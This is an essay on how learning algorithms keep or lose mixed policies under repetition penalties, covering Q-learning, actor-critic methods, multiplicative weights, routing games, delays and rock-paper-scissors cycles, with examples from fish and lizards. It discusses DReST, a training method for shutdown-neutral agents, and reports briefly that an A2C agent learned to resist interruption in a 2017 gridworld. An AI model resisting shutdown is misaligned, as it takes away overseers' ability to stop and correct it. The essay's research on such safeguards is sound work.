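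A Q-learner that chooses B 1% of the time updates Q_B only that often, so Q_B rises slowly when B becomes more rewarding. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning corrects for this by dividing the step size by the probability of the chosen option. An option chosen with probability p_i is then updated with a step 1/p_i times the usual size, so on average all the estimates move at the same rate. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) suggests the same correction.

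With small steps, the gap between two estimates changes at the rate f_A − f_B − D, where f_A and f_B are the rewards and one unit of time is 1/α updates. Under softmax, p changes at p(1 − p)/τ times that rate, and D equals τ ln(p/(1 − p)). Together these give

dp/dt = p(1 − p)[(f_A − f_B)/τ − ln(p/(1 − p))].

The first term in the brackets gives the replicator equation, divided by the temperature. The logarithm pushes the policy towards an even split, regardless of how the rewards compare. Biologists use a similar equation, the replicator-mutator equation, for populations in which mutation keeps producing types that selection removes. Exploration similarly keeps a softmax learner using every option. Garrido-Merchán notes that this equation is only an approximation for ordinary Q-learning.

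The correction can make the estimate overshoot. With α = 0.1 and a probability of 1%, the adjusted step size is 0.1/0.01 = 10, so a single reward would move the estimate by ten times the gap between it and the reward. The trainer has to cap the adjusted step size at 1 or choose α below the smallest probability. Overshooting matters especially under a repetition penalty, because the rarest option gets the largest step and also earns an unusually high reward.

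### Why DReST's designers rejected softmax

Thornley and colleagues considered applying softmax to a value-based learner's estimates but rejected it. A DReST agent should choose its trajectory-length at random, but it should also stop making moves that waste time or miss coins. The estimates for good and bad moves converge to values a finite distance apart, so softmax always gives the bad moves some probability.

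At a fixed temperature, this can be a serious problem. In most of the gridworlds, a coin loses 5% of its value for each move it takes to reach, so an agent that bumps into a wall once loses about 5% of its return. Suppose the return is 1, the temperature is 0.05, and the only alternative is a good move. The agent would then bump into the wall 27% of the time, compared with 0.7% at a temperature of 0.01.

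Lowering the temperature gradually to zero would answer the objection in principle. The bad move's probability would fall to zero because its estimate stays 0.05 below the other. The two lengths could remain in use because the penalty can bring their estimates closer together as the temperature falls. To keep a mixture of two thirds and one third, for example, the gap between their estimates has to stay at 0.69τ. Bell and colleagues' slowly cooled learners reached such a mixture, although their task had no bad options to eliminate.

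The difficulty is that a low temperature requires a small step size. In the main DReST settings, near an even split, the average reward for a length falls by about 0.035 for each percentage point that the agent adds to that length's share, so c is about 3.5. At a temperature of 0.01, α would have to be below about 0.011, even if the agent saw exact average rewards. Actual DReST rewards vary a lot from run to run, so training might need even smaller steps. But the bad moves would not have to disappear completely, since the REINFORCE agents also kept making one move in a thousand at random.

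A designer could also have the agent use softmax only to choose between a long and a short run, then choose each move greedily for a run of that length. Bad moves would disappear at any temperature. If both lengths had the same value, the agent would also choose them equally often at any temperature, so the temperature could stay high. At τ = 1, the stability condition allows any α below about 0.7.

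This answers the objection for a simple gridworld, but not for long tasks in which no single decision settles the length. And if a designer can isolate the choice of length, a coin toss could make that choice, with no need for a repetition penalty. The agent would then learn only to do well at the length assigned to it. DReST is also meant to teach the agent not to give anything up to get a longer run, and training with assigned lengths gives little reason to expect that.

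A learner can instead apply softmax to the sum of each option's past rewards rather than to an estimate of its average reward. A move that is always worse than another by 0.05 then falls further behind with every update, and its probability goes to zero. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm proved that learners of this kind eliminate every option that is always worse than another. The learner can still mix two lengths, because with small steps it follows the replicator equation and rests exactly at the mixture where both earn equal reward. However, its scores work like those in a policy-gradient learner and no longer estimate what each option is worth, so this does little to defend value-based methods.

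The DReST experiments did not include a Q-learner, so nobody has yet tested these alternatives on the reward itself.

### Actor-critic methods

Actor-critic methods, such as PPO and A2C, estimate values but do not use them to choose actions. They adjust the policy (the actor) directly and use the critic's value estimates only as a baseline against which to compare each reward.

The critic's errors do much less harm than errors in Q-learning. Suppose the critic's estimate is b, and the actor gives A and B scores that softmax turns into probabilities. When the agent chooses A, the algorithm raises A's score in proportion to (1 − p)(f_A − b). When it chooses B, the algorithm lowers A's score in proportion to p(f_B − b). The average change is therefore proportional to

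p(1 − p)(f_A − b) − (1 − p)p(f_B − b) = p(1 − p)(f_A − f_B),

and b cancels out. A wrong estimate makes the updates noisier but does not change the mixture at which they balance. In Q-learning, an error in the gap between two estimates changes the policy immediately, and the lower the temperature, the larger the change.

The cancellation is incomplete in tasks with several steps because the algorithm may use the critic's estimate of later situations to evaluate an earlier move. PPO and A2C agents still learned to mix trajectory lengths in the DReST gridworlds.

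Some algorithms called actor-critic lack this advantage. Soft actor-critic, for example, trains its actor to match the softmax of the estimated values. With a fixed temperature, it therefore has the same resting points as softmax Q-learning, and it can also overshoot if the actor follows the estimates closely.

Unlike policy-gradient methods, Q-learning works with safe interruptibility, an older shutdown proposal that Thornley and colleagues discuss. Under this proposal, the trainer sometimes interrupts the agent, and the algorithm is designed not to reward the agent for avoiding interruptions. When Leike and colleagues tested agents in a gridworld in 2017, the value-based learner Rainbow allowed shutdown, while the policy-gradient learner A2C learned to resist it. A designer who uses DReST therefore gives up this safeguard in exchange for a policy that can stay mixed.

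## Overshooting and delay: routing games and scale-eating fish

A softmax Q-learner overshoots a mixture if its steps are too large, and a learner that adjusts its probabilities directly can do the same. A penalty based on old choices can also cause overshooting, making the agent swing back and forth between the options.

A rule called multiplicative weights makes the effect of step size easy to calculate. After each round, the learner multiplies the probability of each option by exp(η × reward), where η is the step size, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With two options, this adds η(f_1 − f_2) to the log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. For very small η, the rule follows the replicator equation.

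Suppose that both options have the value v, and that an option with probability p earns v − cp. The rewards then differ by c(1 − 2p). If p is 1/2 + e and e is small, the log odds are about 4e, and the update changes them to 4e − 2ηce. The new deviation from an even split is therefore

(1 − ηc/2)e.

When ηc is below 2, the deviation shrinks without changing sign. When ηc is between 2 and 4, each update carries the agent past the even split, but to a point closer to it than before. When ηc is above 4, small deviations grow. An agent that starts by choosing A 90% of the time behaves as follows:

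| Update | ηc = 1 | ηc = 3 | ηc = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 80% | 45% | 14% |
| 2 | 69% | 53% | 86% |
| 3 | 60% | 49% | 14% |
| 4 | 55% | 51% | 86% |
| 5 | 53% | 50% | 14% |

With ηc = 5, an agent that starts at 51% moves to 49%, 52%, 47% and 55%, and ends up in the same cycle between 14% and 86%. Even at ηc = 4.05, barely above the limit, the agent alternates between about 40% and 60%.

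If the options differ in value and the equal-reward mixture is q, the multiplier becomes 1 − 2ηcq(1 − q). Small deviations then shrink if ηc is below 1/[q(1 − q)]. For the 75% mixture in the opening example, this limit is 5.33, so uneven mixtures remain stable at somewhat larger steps than even ones. Above the limit, however, their behaviour can be much more complicated.

### Drivers who change roads together

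Traffic is the best-studied case. Drivers choose between two roads that get slower as they fill, and each driver becomes less likely to take a road that was slow the day before. If the drivers react too strongly, most of them leave the crowded road at once and crowd the other one.

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studies two drivers who start with the same probabilities. When the roads are identical, the drivers' update is exactly the one in the last column of the table. The paper proves that almost every starting point leads to the two-step cycle.

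In their other example, one road slows down 1.4 times as much per driver, and the mixture is 75% and 25%. The update is the same as in the opening example with a step size of 15. Drivers who start at 50% move to 99.8%, 51%, 99.7%, 45%, 99.9% and 75%. Drivers who start at 51% move to 99.7%, 47%, 99.9%, 66%, 94% and 14%. After six updates, the difference has grown from one percentage point to 61. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that this update is chaotic, in the sense that it has cycles of every length and infinitely many starting points that never lead to a cycle.

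*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) extended the analysis to a large population of drivers. If the mixture is even, the drivers either settle down or enter the two-step cycle, but if it is uneven, chaos always appears once ηc is large enough. As ηc rises towards that point, the two-step cycle gives way to a cycle of four steps, then eight and so on, a pattern called period doubling. The theorem guarantees only that irregular paths exist, so a typical starting point may still lead to a regular cycle.

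The number of drivers matters as much as the step size, because doubling the drivers doubles the difference in travel time. Any fixed step, however small, is therefore too large if there are enough drivers. In training, a stronger penalty has the same effect as more drivers.

As the replicator equation predicts, the long-run average of p is exactly the equal-reward mixture q. Chotibut and colleagues proved that this holds at any step size, even when p itself is chaotic. Each update adds 2ηc(q − p) to the log odds. Since the log odds stay within fixed limits, these additions must average to zero, so p must average q. This result depends on a linear penalty. When travel times follow a more general polynomial, the two roads' average travel times are still equal, but the average of p may differ from q.

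The swings raise the average penalty even when the average split is correct. In the cycle between 14% and 86%, the penalty averages 0.75c, compared with 0.5c at an even split. As ηc grows, nearly all the drivers take the same road on any given day, and their average travel time approaches twice the best possible. Chotibut and colleagues also cite simulations in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a related algorithm failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy rules.

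### Cycles and chaos in genetics

Populations with separate generations change in steps too. In the 1950s, as May recounts in *Necessity and Chance*, the ecologists Moran and Ricker studied equations that calculate each generation's size from that of the last. They were looking for stable populations, but their calculations also produced cycles and hints of irregular behaviour. Researchers recognised the importance of these results only in the 1970s. May's standard example is x′ = ax(1 − x), which can be chaotic when a is between about 3.57 and 4. Errors in the starting value then grow exponentially, so measuring it ten times more precisely extends a forecast by only a fixed number of generations.

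These equations describe the size of a population, which overshoots more easily than the share of one type does. Suppose the fitness of each of two asexual types depends linearly on their shares. Because fitness can't be negative, raising a type's share in one generation never lowers its share in the next, so the population can't jump from one side of a stable mixture to the other.

Altenberg (1991), in *Chaos from Linear Frequency-Dependent Selection*, found that sexual populations can cycle or become chaotic even when fitness is linear. In the model, a gene has two versions and every individual carries two copies, which makes three genotypes. The general condition is that individuals with one copy of each version harm all three genotypes, including their own, for example by cannibalism, attracting predators or spreading disease. A cycle and chaos can both be stable in the same population,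 in which case the starting point determines which occurs.

Fitness can also depend exponentially on payoff, as multiplicative-weights updates do. *Nonlinear frequency-dependent selection at a single locus with two alleles* finds period doubling in such a model when selection favours encounters between different types strongly enough.

Biologists can judge how close a real population is to overshooting by plotting the change in a type's share per generation against the share itself. The slope D of this plot at the mixture equals the multiplier minus 1, which is −ηc/2 for the two equal options above. Richard Lewontin showed in 1958 that small deviations from the mixture shrink if D is between −2 and 0. *Frequency dependence and the predictability of evolution in a changing environment* (Chevin, Gompert and Nosil, 2022) gives four estimates of D, all well inside this range: −0.23 for a wild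 plant, −0.27 for fruit flies in a laboratory, −0.95 for a damselfly and −1.06 for a stick insect.

Random disturbances can still sustain oscillations that would otherwise die out. If every generation adds a random change with variance σ², the variance of the share settles at σ²/[−D(2 + D)]. At D = −1.8 this is 2.8σ², and the correlation between one change and the next is D/2, or −0.9, so a fall nearly always follows a rise. Sampling noise disturbs a learner in a similar way. If successive changes in the policy are strongly negatively correlated, the step size is probably close to the limit, even if the policy stays near the mixture.

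### Scale-eating fish

*Perissodus microlepis*, a cichlid fish in Lake Tanganyika, tears scales from the sides of other fish and eats them. Its mouth bends to the left or right. In the experiments reported in *Handed Foraging Behavior in Scale-Eating Cichlid Fish* (Lee, Kusche and Meyer, 2012), 80% of the flanks damaged by right-mouthed fish were left flanks, and 75% of the flanks damaged by left-mouthed fish were right flanks.

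Michio Hori proposed in 1993 that prey guard the side from which most attacks come, which gives the rarer form of scale-eating fish an advantage. The two forms are about equally common on average, but according to *An Evolutionary Hypothesis of Binary Opposition in Functional Incompatibility about Habenular Asymmetry*, each form's share moves between 35% and 65% with a period of four to five years.

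One proposed explanation is that the fish take time to mature. When the rarer form does well, it leaves more young, but by the time those young can breed, their form may no longer be rare.

The replicator equation shows how long a delay has to be to sustain an oscillation. Take two options of equal value again, and suppose that the penalty depends on the probabilities from exactly T earlier:

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × c[1 − 2p(t − T)].

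For a small deviation e from an even split, this becomes

de/dt = −(c/2) e(t − T).

Without a delay, e shrinks smoothly to zero. As T increases, a steady oscillation e = cos(ωt) first becomes possible when T reaches a quarter of the oscillation's period. Then ωT = π/2 and ω = c/2, so cT = π. The mixture is stable only while cT is below π. Ben-Khalifa, El-Azouzi and Hayel (2017), in *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays*, derived this limit for two-option games in general. They also proved that a small, stable cycle appears just beyond the limit and grows with the square root of the excess delay.

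Near the limit, the period is four times the delay, so a cycle of four to five years would need a delay of 12 to 15 months. Lee and colleagues' laboratory fish matured in six to nine months, which seems too short to explain that delay, though fish in the lake may mature more slowly.

Slow maturation alone may also be the wrong kind of delay to sustain the oscillation. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* compares two models with delays. In one, individuals copy types that did well some time ago, and long delays destabilise the mixture. In the other, new individuals are born some time after their parents played, and no delay destabilises it. A lag in the prey's habits is a better candidate, because the predators' present success would then depend on their past shares. Random disturbances might also sustain an oscillation that would otherwise fade.

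The data are in dispute. Hori attributed the direction of the mouth to a single gene, but Lee and colleagues cite a review that found the breeding records inconsistent with this. *Gene(s) and individual feeding behavior* suggests that many genes and possibly feeding experience shape the mouth. Lee and colleagues also cite measurements in which mouth shapes form a continuous range with one peak in the middle, but *Measuring and evaluating morphological asymmetry in fish* reports two distinct forms of jaw. If many fish are nearly symmetrical, the recorded shares depend partly on how researchers classify them.

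If fish partly learn which side to attack, the shares could change before a new generation matures, which would complicate the explanation further. *Acquisition of Lateralized Predation Behavior Associated with Development of Mouth Asymmetry* describes young wild fish whose stomachs held scales from both sides of their prey, and older fish that had specialised. Lee and colleagues, however, found that most laboratory fish already favoured one side at two months.

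### Old counts in training

A trainer introduces a delay by calculating the penalty from old choices. One unit of time in the replicator equation corresponds to 1/η updates, so with c = 0.8 and η = 0.1, an even mixture is stable if the counts are less than about 39 updates old. When steps are large, even a short delay matters. For a delay of n updates, the exact condition is

ηc < 4 sin[π/(4n + 2)],

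so a delay of one update lowers the limit on ηc from 4 to 2.

The limit also depends on how the trainer combines choices of different ages. The conditions for a fading average, an even window and a partly current count come from Ben-Khalifa and colleagues:

| The penalty depends on | Condition for stability | Limit when c = 0.8 and η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The policy exactly T earlier | cT < π | 39 updates |
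| All choices within the last W, equally weighted | cW < π² | 123 updates |
| A snapshot of the policy, renewed every M updates | ηcM < 4 | 50 updates |
| An exponentially fading average | Always stable | None |
| The current policy for at least half the weight, an older one for the rest | Always stable | None |

The snapshot condition follows from the step-size condition. While the snapshot stays the same, the penalty does too, so M updates have the same effect as one update with a step M times as large.

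An exponentially fading average always works for small steps because it gives the most weight to the newest choices. Suppose that it forgets old choices over a time S. Small deviations then obey

e″ + e′/S + (c/2S)e = 0,

which is the equation of a spring with friction. Oscillations occur if cS is above 1/2, but they always die out. They can take a long time to do so if the memory is long. With c = 0.8, η = 0.1 and a memory of 500 updates, each cycle lasts about 700 updates and is half as large as the one before.

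An archive that weights all past choices equally is worse. Small oscillations in the policy still fade, but only in proportion to t^(−1/4), so halving them takes another 15 times the training done so far. Oscillations in the archive's contents fade much faster, in proportion to t^(−3/4), so a trainer who checks only the archive may think the agent has settled while its current policy is still swinging.

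Many algorithms train on a replay buffer, which stores past choices and their rewards. If the stored rewards include the repetition penalty and the algorithm samples the buffer evenly, the penalty behaves like one based on an even window the length of the buffer. The trainer can avoid this by storing the rewards without the penalty and calculating it from recent choices each time the algorithm uses a stored reward.

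Rewards that compare answers within one group, such as GAPO's, have no delay, because all the answers come from the same policy. DReST has only a short delay, because it restarts its count with each series. When Cullen and colleagues trained language models, a series lasted eight updates, so no count was more than seven updates old.

### Smaller steps, limits and fresh counts

Reducing the step size prevents overshooting and makes a delay of a given number of updates less harmful, but it slows learning. With exact rewards, an agent near an even split reaches it fastest at ηc = 2, so much smaller steps are worthwhile only if the rewards are noisy or the counts are old. Smaller steps cannot remove cycles that come from the structure of the rewards, as in rock-paper-scissors.

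A trainer who doesn't know the penalty c can shrink the step size η during training. If η is 1/√n at update n, an even mixture becomes stable once n exceeds c²/16, so doubling the penalty makes the unstable phase four times as long. Chotibut and colleagues point out that shrinking steps never restore stability if the number of drivers grows fast enough, and growth proportional to √n can be enough. Strengthening the penalty as the steps shrink could cause the same problem, much as lowering a Q-learner's temperature can make its mixture unstable.

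Changing the update rule can also help. Palaiopanos and colleagues write the rule as multiplying each probability by (1 − ε)^cost. They proved that the learners settle in every routing game of this kind if they multiply by 1 − ε × cost instead, for any ε that keeps the factor positive. In their example with identical roads, ε is just below 1, which is equivalent to η = 10 in the exponential rule. The linear rule makes much smaller changes at the same ε, which explains part of its advantage.

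Capping the rewards makes the swings smaller but does not necessarily stop them. Suppose v = 1, c = 1 and η = 5, so both options earn 0.5 at an even split. A cap of 0.6 does not affect rewards near the even split, so the split remains unstable, but A's share now alternates between 35% and 65% instead of 14% and 86%. A cap of 0.45 stops the cycle, but both options then earn 0.45 whenever A's share is between 45% and 55%, so the agent can settle anywhere in that range. Caps are more useful against rare, very large rewards, such as those that made training unstable in the DReST experiments with strong penalties.

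Counting only recent choices removes the delay, but the counts are noisier because they include fewer choices. If an agent chooses A half the time, A's share of its last ten choices has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, compared with 5 for its last hundred. A fading average over a moderate number of choices is usually a good compromise. If the trainer can read the agent's probabilities directly, as an entropy bonus requires, it can calculate the penalty without counts and avoid both the delay and the noise.

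## Rock-paper-scissors: cycles that smaller steps do not remove

Some rewards make a learner cycle even when smaller steps stop it from overshooting and fresher counts remove the oscillations caused by delay. This can happen when each option does well against one rival and badly against another, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The best-known natural case is the side-blotched lizard of the western United States and Mexico. In the breeding season the males have orange, blue or yellow throats, and males of each colour find mates differently. The New York Times (2026) reports that orange males guard as many as six females on a large territory and take females from blue males. A blue male guards only one or two females, closely enough to chase yellow males away. Yellow males hold no territory and mate secretly with females that orange males guard poorly. So orange beats blue, blue beats yellow, and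 yellow beats orange.

Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, found that each type of male could invade one of the others when rare, but lost ground to the third once it was common. They collected their field data at a site in California from 1990 to 1995. According to the summary in Tough Little Birds' *Featured paper* (2012), orange males increased for two years, then declined as yellow males took their females. Yellow males soon lost ground to blue males, and by the fifth year orange males were increasing again.

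### Whether the lizards still cycle

Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, extended the record to 2013 and found oscillations of four to five years. Most of these lizards breed in only one season, so a cycle takes four or five generations. They fitted the replicator equation to the yearly changes, and its equilibrium was 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow. These are shares of the gene variants they believed produce the colours, not of males.

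However, the fitted equation does not cycle for ever. Each colour does worst when it is common, and from most starting points the shares would spiral in to the balance point within five to eight years. Friedman and colleagues think that weather and crowding keep the oscillations going by moving the balance point every year. In many years it moves so far that one colour's share at that point is zero.

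An experiment supports the role of weather. In 1999 the researchers stocked three other rock outcrops with young lizards bred in the laboratory. Orange variants were most common on one outcrop, blue on another and yellow on the third. All four populations, including the original, were out of step at the start, but within ten generations they were cycling roughly together. Hot and cool summers affect all four places at once, so they could have synchronised the cycles.

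Friedman and colleagues assumed a gene with three variants, one for each colour, but Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two. All 44 orange males they tested had two copies of one variant, while 42 of 45 blue males and 16 of 20 yellow males had at least one copy of the other (the blue variant). Corl and colleagues suggest that a male with the blue variant turns yellow if it fails to get a territory. In 14 years of surveys, the shares of blue and yellow males rose and fell together, as this explanation predicts.

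The cycles are therefore real, but the balance of 38%, 40% and 22% depends on a genetic model that is probably wrong. The new model, which has two variants instead of three, also fits the length of the cycles better. One version of it cycles every six generations, compared with 44 for a three-variant model. It also maintains the colours more reliably. In simulated populations of 100 lizards, the three-variant model lost a variant in 91% of runs, while the two-variant model lost one in 3% when 40% of the males with the blue variant became yellow. Real populations have lost the three-colour system eight times, although it has lasted for millions of years elsewhere.

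Biologists disagree about how common such games are. Sinervo and Calsbeek (2006), in *The Developmental, Physiological, Neural and Genetical Causes and Consequences of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, called them common in nature, while Corl and colleagues write that examples in other species remain rare.

### The three-option game

A penalty on each option's own frequency cannot produce a cycle in continuous time. As with a symmetric similarity penalty, a quantity Φ keeps rising under the replicator equation. Here Φ is the total area under the options' reward curves, each measured from zero to the option's current share. A cycle would return the learner to its earlier shares, so Φ would have to fall back to its earlier value, which is impossible.

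In rock-paper-scissors, more rock raises the reward for paper, but more paper lowers the reward for rock. No quantity like Φ exists when two options affect each other in opposite directions like this. Suppose a trainer compares each of an agent's choices with its recent ones and pays a for each win, takes away b for each defeat, and also subtracts c for each repetition. If R, P and S are the agent's shares of rock, paper and scissors, the rewards are

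f_R = aS − bP − cR, f_P = aR − bS − cP, f_S = aP − bR − cS.

To find out whether the agent approaches the even mixture, one can follow the product of the three shares, RPS. The product is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are equal, and falls to zero when any option disappears. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of each share grows at the rate f_i − f̄, so the logarithm of the product grows at f_R + f_P + f_S − 3f̄. The three rewards add up to a − b − c. With s = R² + P² + S², the average reward f̄ is (a − b)(1 − s)/2 − cs. The growth rate of ln(RPS) is therefore

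(3s − 1)[c + (a − b)/2].

The factor 3s − 1 is zero at the even mixture and positive everywhere else, so the sign of the square brackets determines the direction. The even mixture is stable when

c > (b − a)/2.

Without a repetition penalty, an agent spirals in towards equal shares of rock, paper and scissors if a win gains more than a defeat loses. If a defeat loses more, the agent spirals out towards policies that play almost only one option at a time. If the two amounts are equal (a = b), the product of the three shares never changes, so the agent circles forever on a loop set by its starting point. For example, an agent that starts with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors keeps moving each option's share between 19% and 50%. Plain softmax gradient also follows closed loops when a = b, but they have a slightly different shape.

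Any positive penalty on repetition turns the loops of the balanced game into inward spirals, and so does an entropy bonus. Near the even mixture, a bonus of strength τ acts like a penalty of c = 3τ, so the mixture is stable when τ exceeds (b − a)/6.

The condition also explains why Friedman and colleagues' fitted population settles down. Sinervo and Calsbeek call a game "apostatic" if each type does worst against its own kind, and "true" rock-paper-scissors if its own kind is neither its best nor its worst opponent. In the three-option game, apostatic means that c is greater than b, so c is also greater than (b − a)/2. Earlier estimates for the lizards, based only on the number of offspring each male sired, suggested true rock-paper-scissors. Friedman and colleagues also counted whether the offspring survived to adulthood, which may be why they found a stronger disadvantage for common colours.

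### What finite steps add

A learner with finite steps needs a stronger penalty. Take multiplicative weights with a = b = 1. Near the even mixture, each update turns the deviation through an angle and multiplies its size by

√[(1 − ηc/3)² + η²/3].

This is below 1 when

η < 6c/(c² + 3).

Without a penalty, the multiplier is √(1 + η²/3), which is above 1 at every step size, so smaller steps slow the growth of the swings but don't stop it. The swings grow because each update moves the agent in a straight line, which always ends slightly outside the loop. They double in size in about 400 updates with η = 0.1, and in about 40,000 with η = 0.01. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, warn that this outward drift can make some of a policy's probabilities so small that they cause numerical errors.

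| Repetition penalty c | Size of the swings after one cycle, with very small steps | Largest stable η |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None |
| 0.01 | 96% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 3% | 1.50 |
| 5 | Almost 0 | 1.07 |

The limit on η is highest at a penalty of about 1.7. Above that, the penalty itself starts to cause overshooting. Weak penalties need small steps. With a penalty of 0.1, training would be stable for any η below 60 if the three options did not affect each other, but the rock-paper-scissors rewards lower this limit to 0.20. A step size that is stable with a simple repetition penalty could therefore produce cycles after a trainer adds a reward that compares options with each other.

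### Learners that keep coming back

Two separate learners can also cycle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved in 2018 that a broad class of learners never settles in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, if both players use every option at equilibrium. The class includes the replicator equation and other learners that choose by each option's total past reward, with entropy or a similar penalty on the policy.

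With more than a few options, the learners' path may never return exactly to its start, but it is Poincaré recurrent, meaning that from almost every starting point the learners come arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, explain the two properties behind this. A cloud of learners with slightly different starting scores can stretch and bend but keeps its volume, because each player's scores change at a rate that depends only on the other player's policy. The differences between scores also stay within limits. A cloud that keeps its volume and stays in a limited region must eventually overlap the place where it started. A repetition penalty breaks this argument because raising an option's score then lowers that option's own reward, so the cloud contracts.

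The average policy does better than the current one. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm proved that the time average of these learners' policies approaches the equilibrium in zero-sum games of this kind. But, as with a Q-learner that keeps switching, the average does not help a trainer who deploys the final policy. Fiez and colleagues also found that when a game's payoffs change in a repeating pattern while its equilibrium stays fixed, the learners are still recurrent but their average policy can miss the equilibrium.

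Averages also adapt slowly when a game changes permanently, because they still include all the old policies. Zhang and colleagues made one match-up in rock-paper-scissors worth six times as much as the other two, then moved the extra weight to a different match-up after 3,000 steps and again after 6,000. The averaged replicator learners were slow to adapt each time. The error left over from the first 3,000 steps takes another 27,000 steps to fall to a tenth of its size.

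As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues replace the replicator equation with the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, in which an option with an above-average reward gains probability in proportion to the excess, however rare the option is. These dynamics converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games without averaging, and they recovered quickly after each change. Zhang and colleagues turned them into a learning algorithm that estimates the rewards from a buffer of recent choices. They proved that the algorithm follows the dynamics if the buffer is large and the policy hardly changes over the length of the buffer.

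Plain softmax gradient is slow to revive a rare option. This matters more in a cycle, because an option starts to earn high rewards just when it is rarest. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* corrects this by changing each option's score in proportion to its advantage, without multiplying by its probability. Hennes and colleagues showed that their method keeps up with the changes in a rock-paper-scissors game whose payoffs shift. It still follows the replicator equation, though, so by itself it circles in a balanced game.

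### Anchoring to a slowly changing policy

DeepNash, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Stratego, used Hennes and colleagues' update rule with an addition that makes the learner settle. The trainer picks a fixed reference policy for the penalty τ ln(p_i/r_i) described earlier. The penalty damps the cycle, and the learner comes to rest somewhere between the reference policy and the equilibrium. The trainer then makes this resting point the new reference policy and repeats the process.

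Suppose that paper's win over rock is worth 2 and the other two wins are worth 1. The equilibrium is then 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. With τ = 0.2 and an even mixture as the first anchor, a single learner rests at these policies:

| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First anchor | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| First resting point | 22.4% | 28.9% | 48.7% |
| Second | 24.0% | 24.9% | 51.1% |
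| Third | 25.0% | 24.7% | 50.3% |
| Equilibrium | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A fixed anchor would leave the learner at the first resting point, with too much paper. Moving the anchor removes this error while letting τ stay large enough to damp the cycle throughout. In the two-player version, each player also receives whatever its opponent loses to the anchor penalty, which keeps the game zero-sum. DeepNash, which uses this method, won 42 of 50 ranked games against human opponents on the Stratego site Gravon in 2022. Stratego players hide the identities of their pieces, so a good player has to bluff unpredictably, and a policy that kept cycling would often be easy to beat.

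### Where a repetition penalty could start to cycle

DReST and GAPO penalise an option only for its own frequency, so they cannot cause these cycles when steps are small and counts are fresh. Three changes to the design could cause them.

A second model that judges novelty and trains at the same time as the agent can cause such cycles, depending on how it is trained. Suppose the judge guesses whether the agent's next answer will be A or B, and the agent loses reward when the guess is right. If the judge also learns from reward, which it receives for correct guesses, the two cycle forever. Once the judge guesses A, the agent moves to B, and the judge follows. But if the judge learns to estimate the probability of A accurately, using the standard log-loss method, it behaves like an average of the agent's past choices in which older choices count less, and small oscillations die out.

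Researchers have observed a cycle of this kind in generative adversarial networks, which are used to generate images. One network produces examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes a test in which the real examples were points in eight clusters. With ordinary training, the generator produced points from one cluster at a time, moving to another as the second network learned to reject them. A language model with a novelty judge might do the same, but this is so far only a possibility.

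Freezing the judge for long periods would not help. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner can treat another agent as a fixed part of its environment only while that agent is not learning. A frozen judge meets that condition, but its scores go out of date, like a penalty based on an old snapshot of the policy, and the agent switches to a different behaviour each time the judge is updated.

Suppose a judge scores similarity asymmetrically, counting X as a repetition of Y, Y of Z, and Z of X, but never the reverse. Each answer then receives the full penalty c for its own share and at most c for the share of one other answer. In the three-option game, a = 0 and b is at most c, so the even mixture is still stable, but the largest stable step can be half as large as it would be without the similarity.

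With five answers, however, the mixture can become unstable. This happens if the answers are arranged in a circle and the judge counts each one as a repetition of every other answer except the one just before it. Each answer's penalty is then smallest when the answer before it is common, so each answer helps the next to grow. The even mixture is unstable at any step size, and the five answers become common one after another, in a repeating cycle. No published training run has shown this. A real judge would have to be quite inconsistent to produce it, and a trainer can prevent it by averaging the judge's scores for each pair in both directions.

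Several agents that lose reward for copying one another could also cycle, depending on which agents are penalised for copying which. Two agents that are each penalised for matching the other settle on different options. This is stable, though neither agent chooses at random. But three agents choosing between two options cycle if the first is penalised for matching the second, the second for matching the third, and the third for matching the first. With only two options, at least two of the agents must match. The one penalised for the match switches, which creates a new match with the agent penalised for copying it. That agent switches next, and the pattern repeats.

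Under the replicator equation, the three agents spiral away from the even mixture unless each is also penalised for repeating its own choices, by more than half the penalty for copying. This too is only a prediction for training systems, but it could matter when one model's outputs serve as the reference for the next model's novelty score. The safest design compares every agent with all the others on equal terms and keeps a penalty on each agent's own repetitions.
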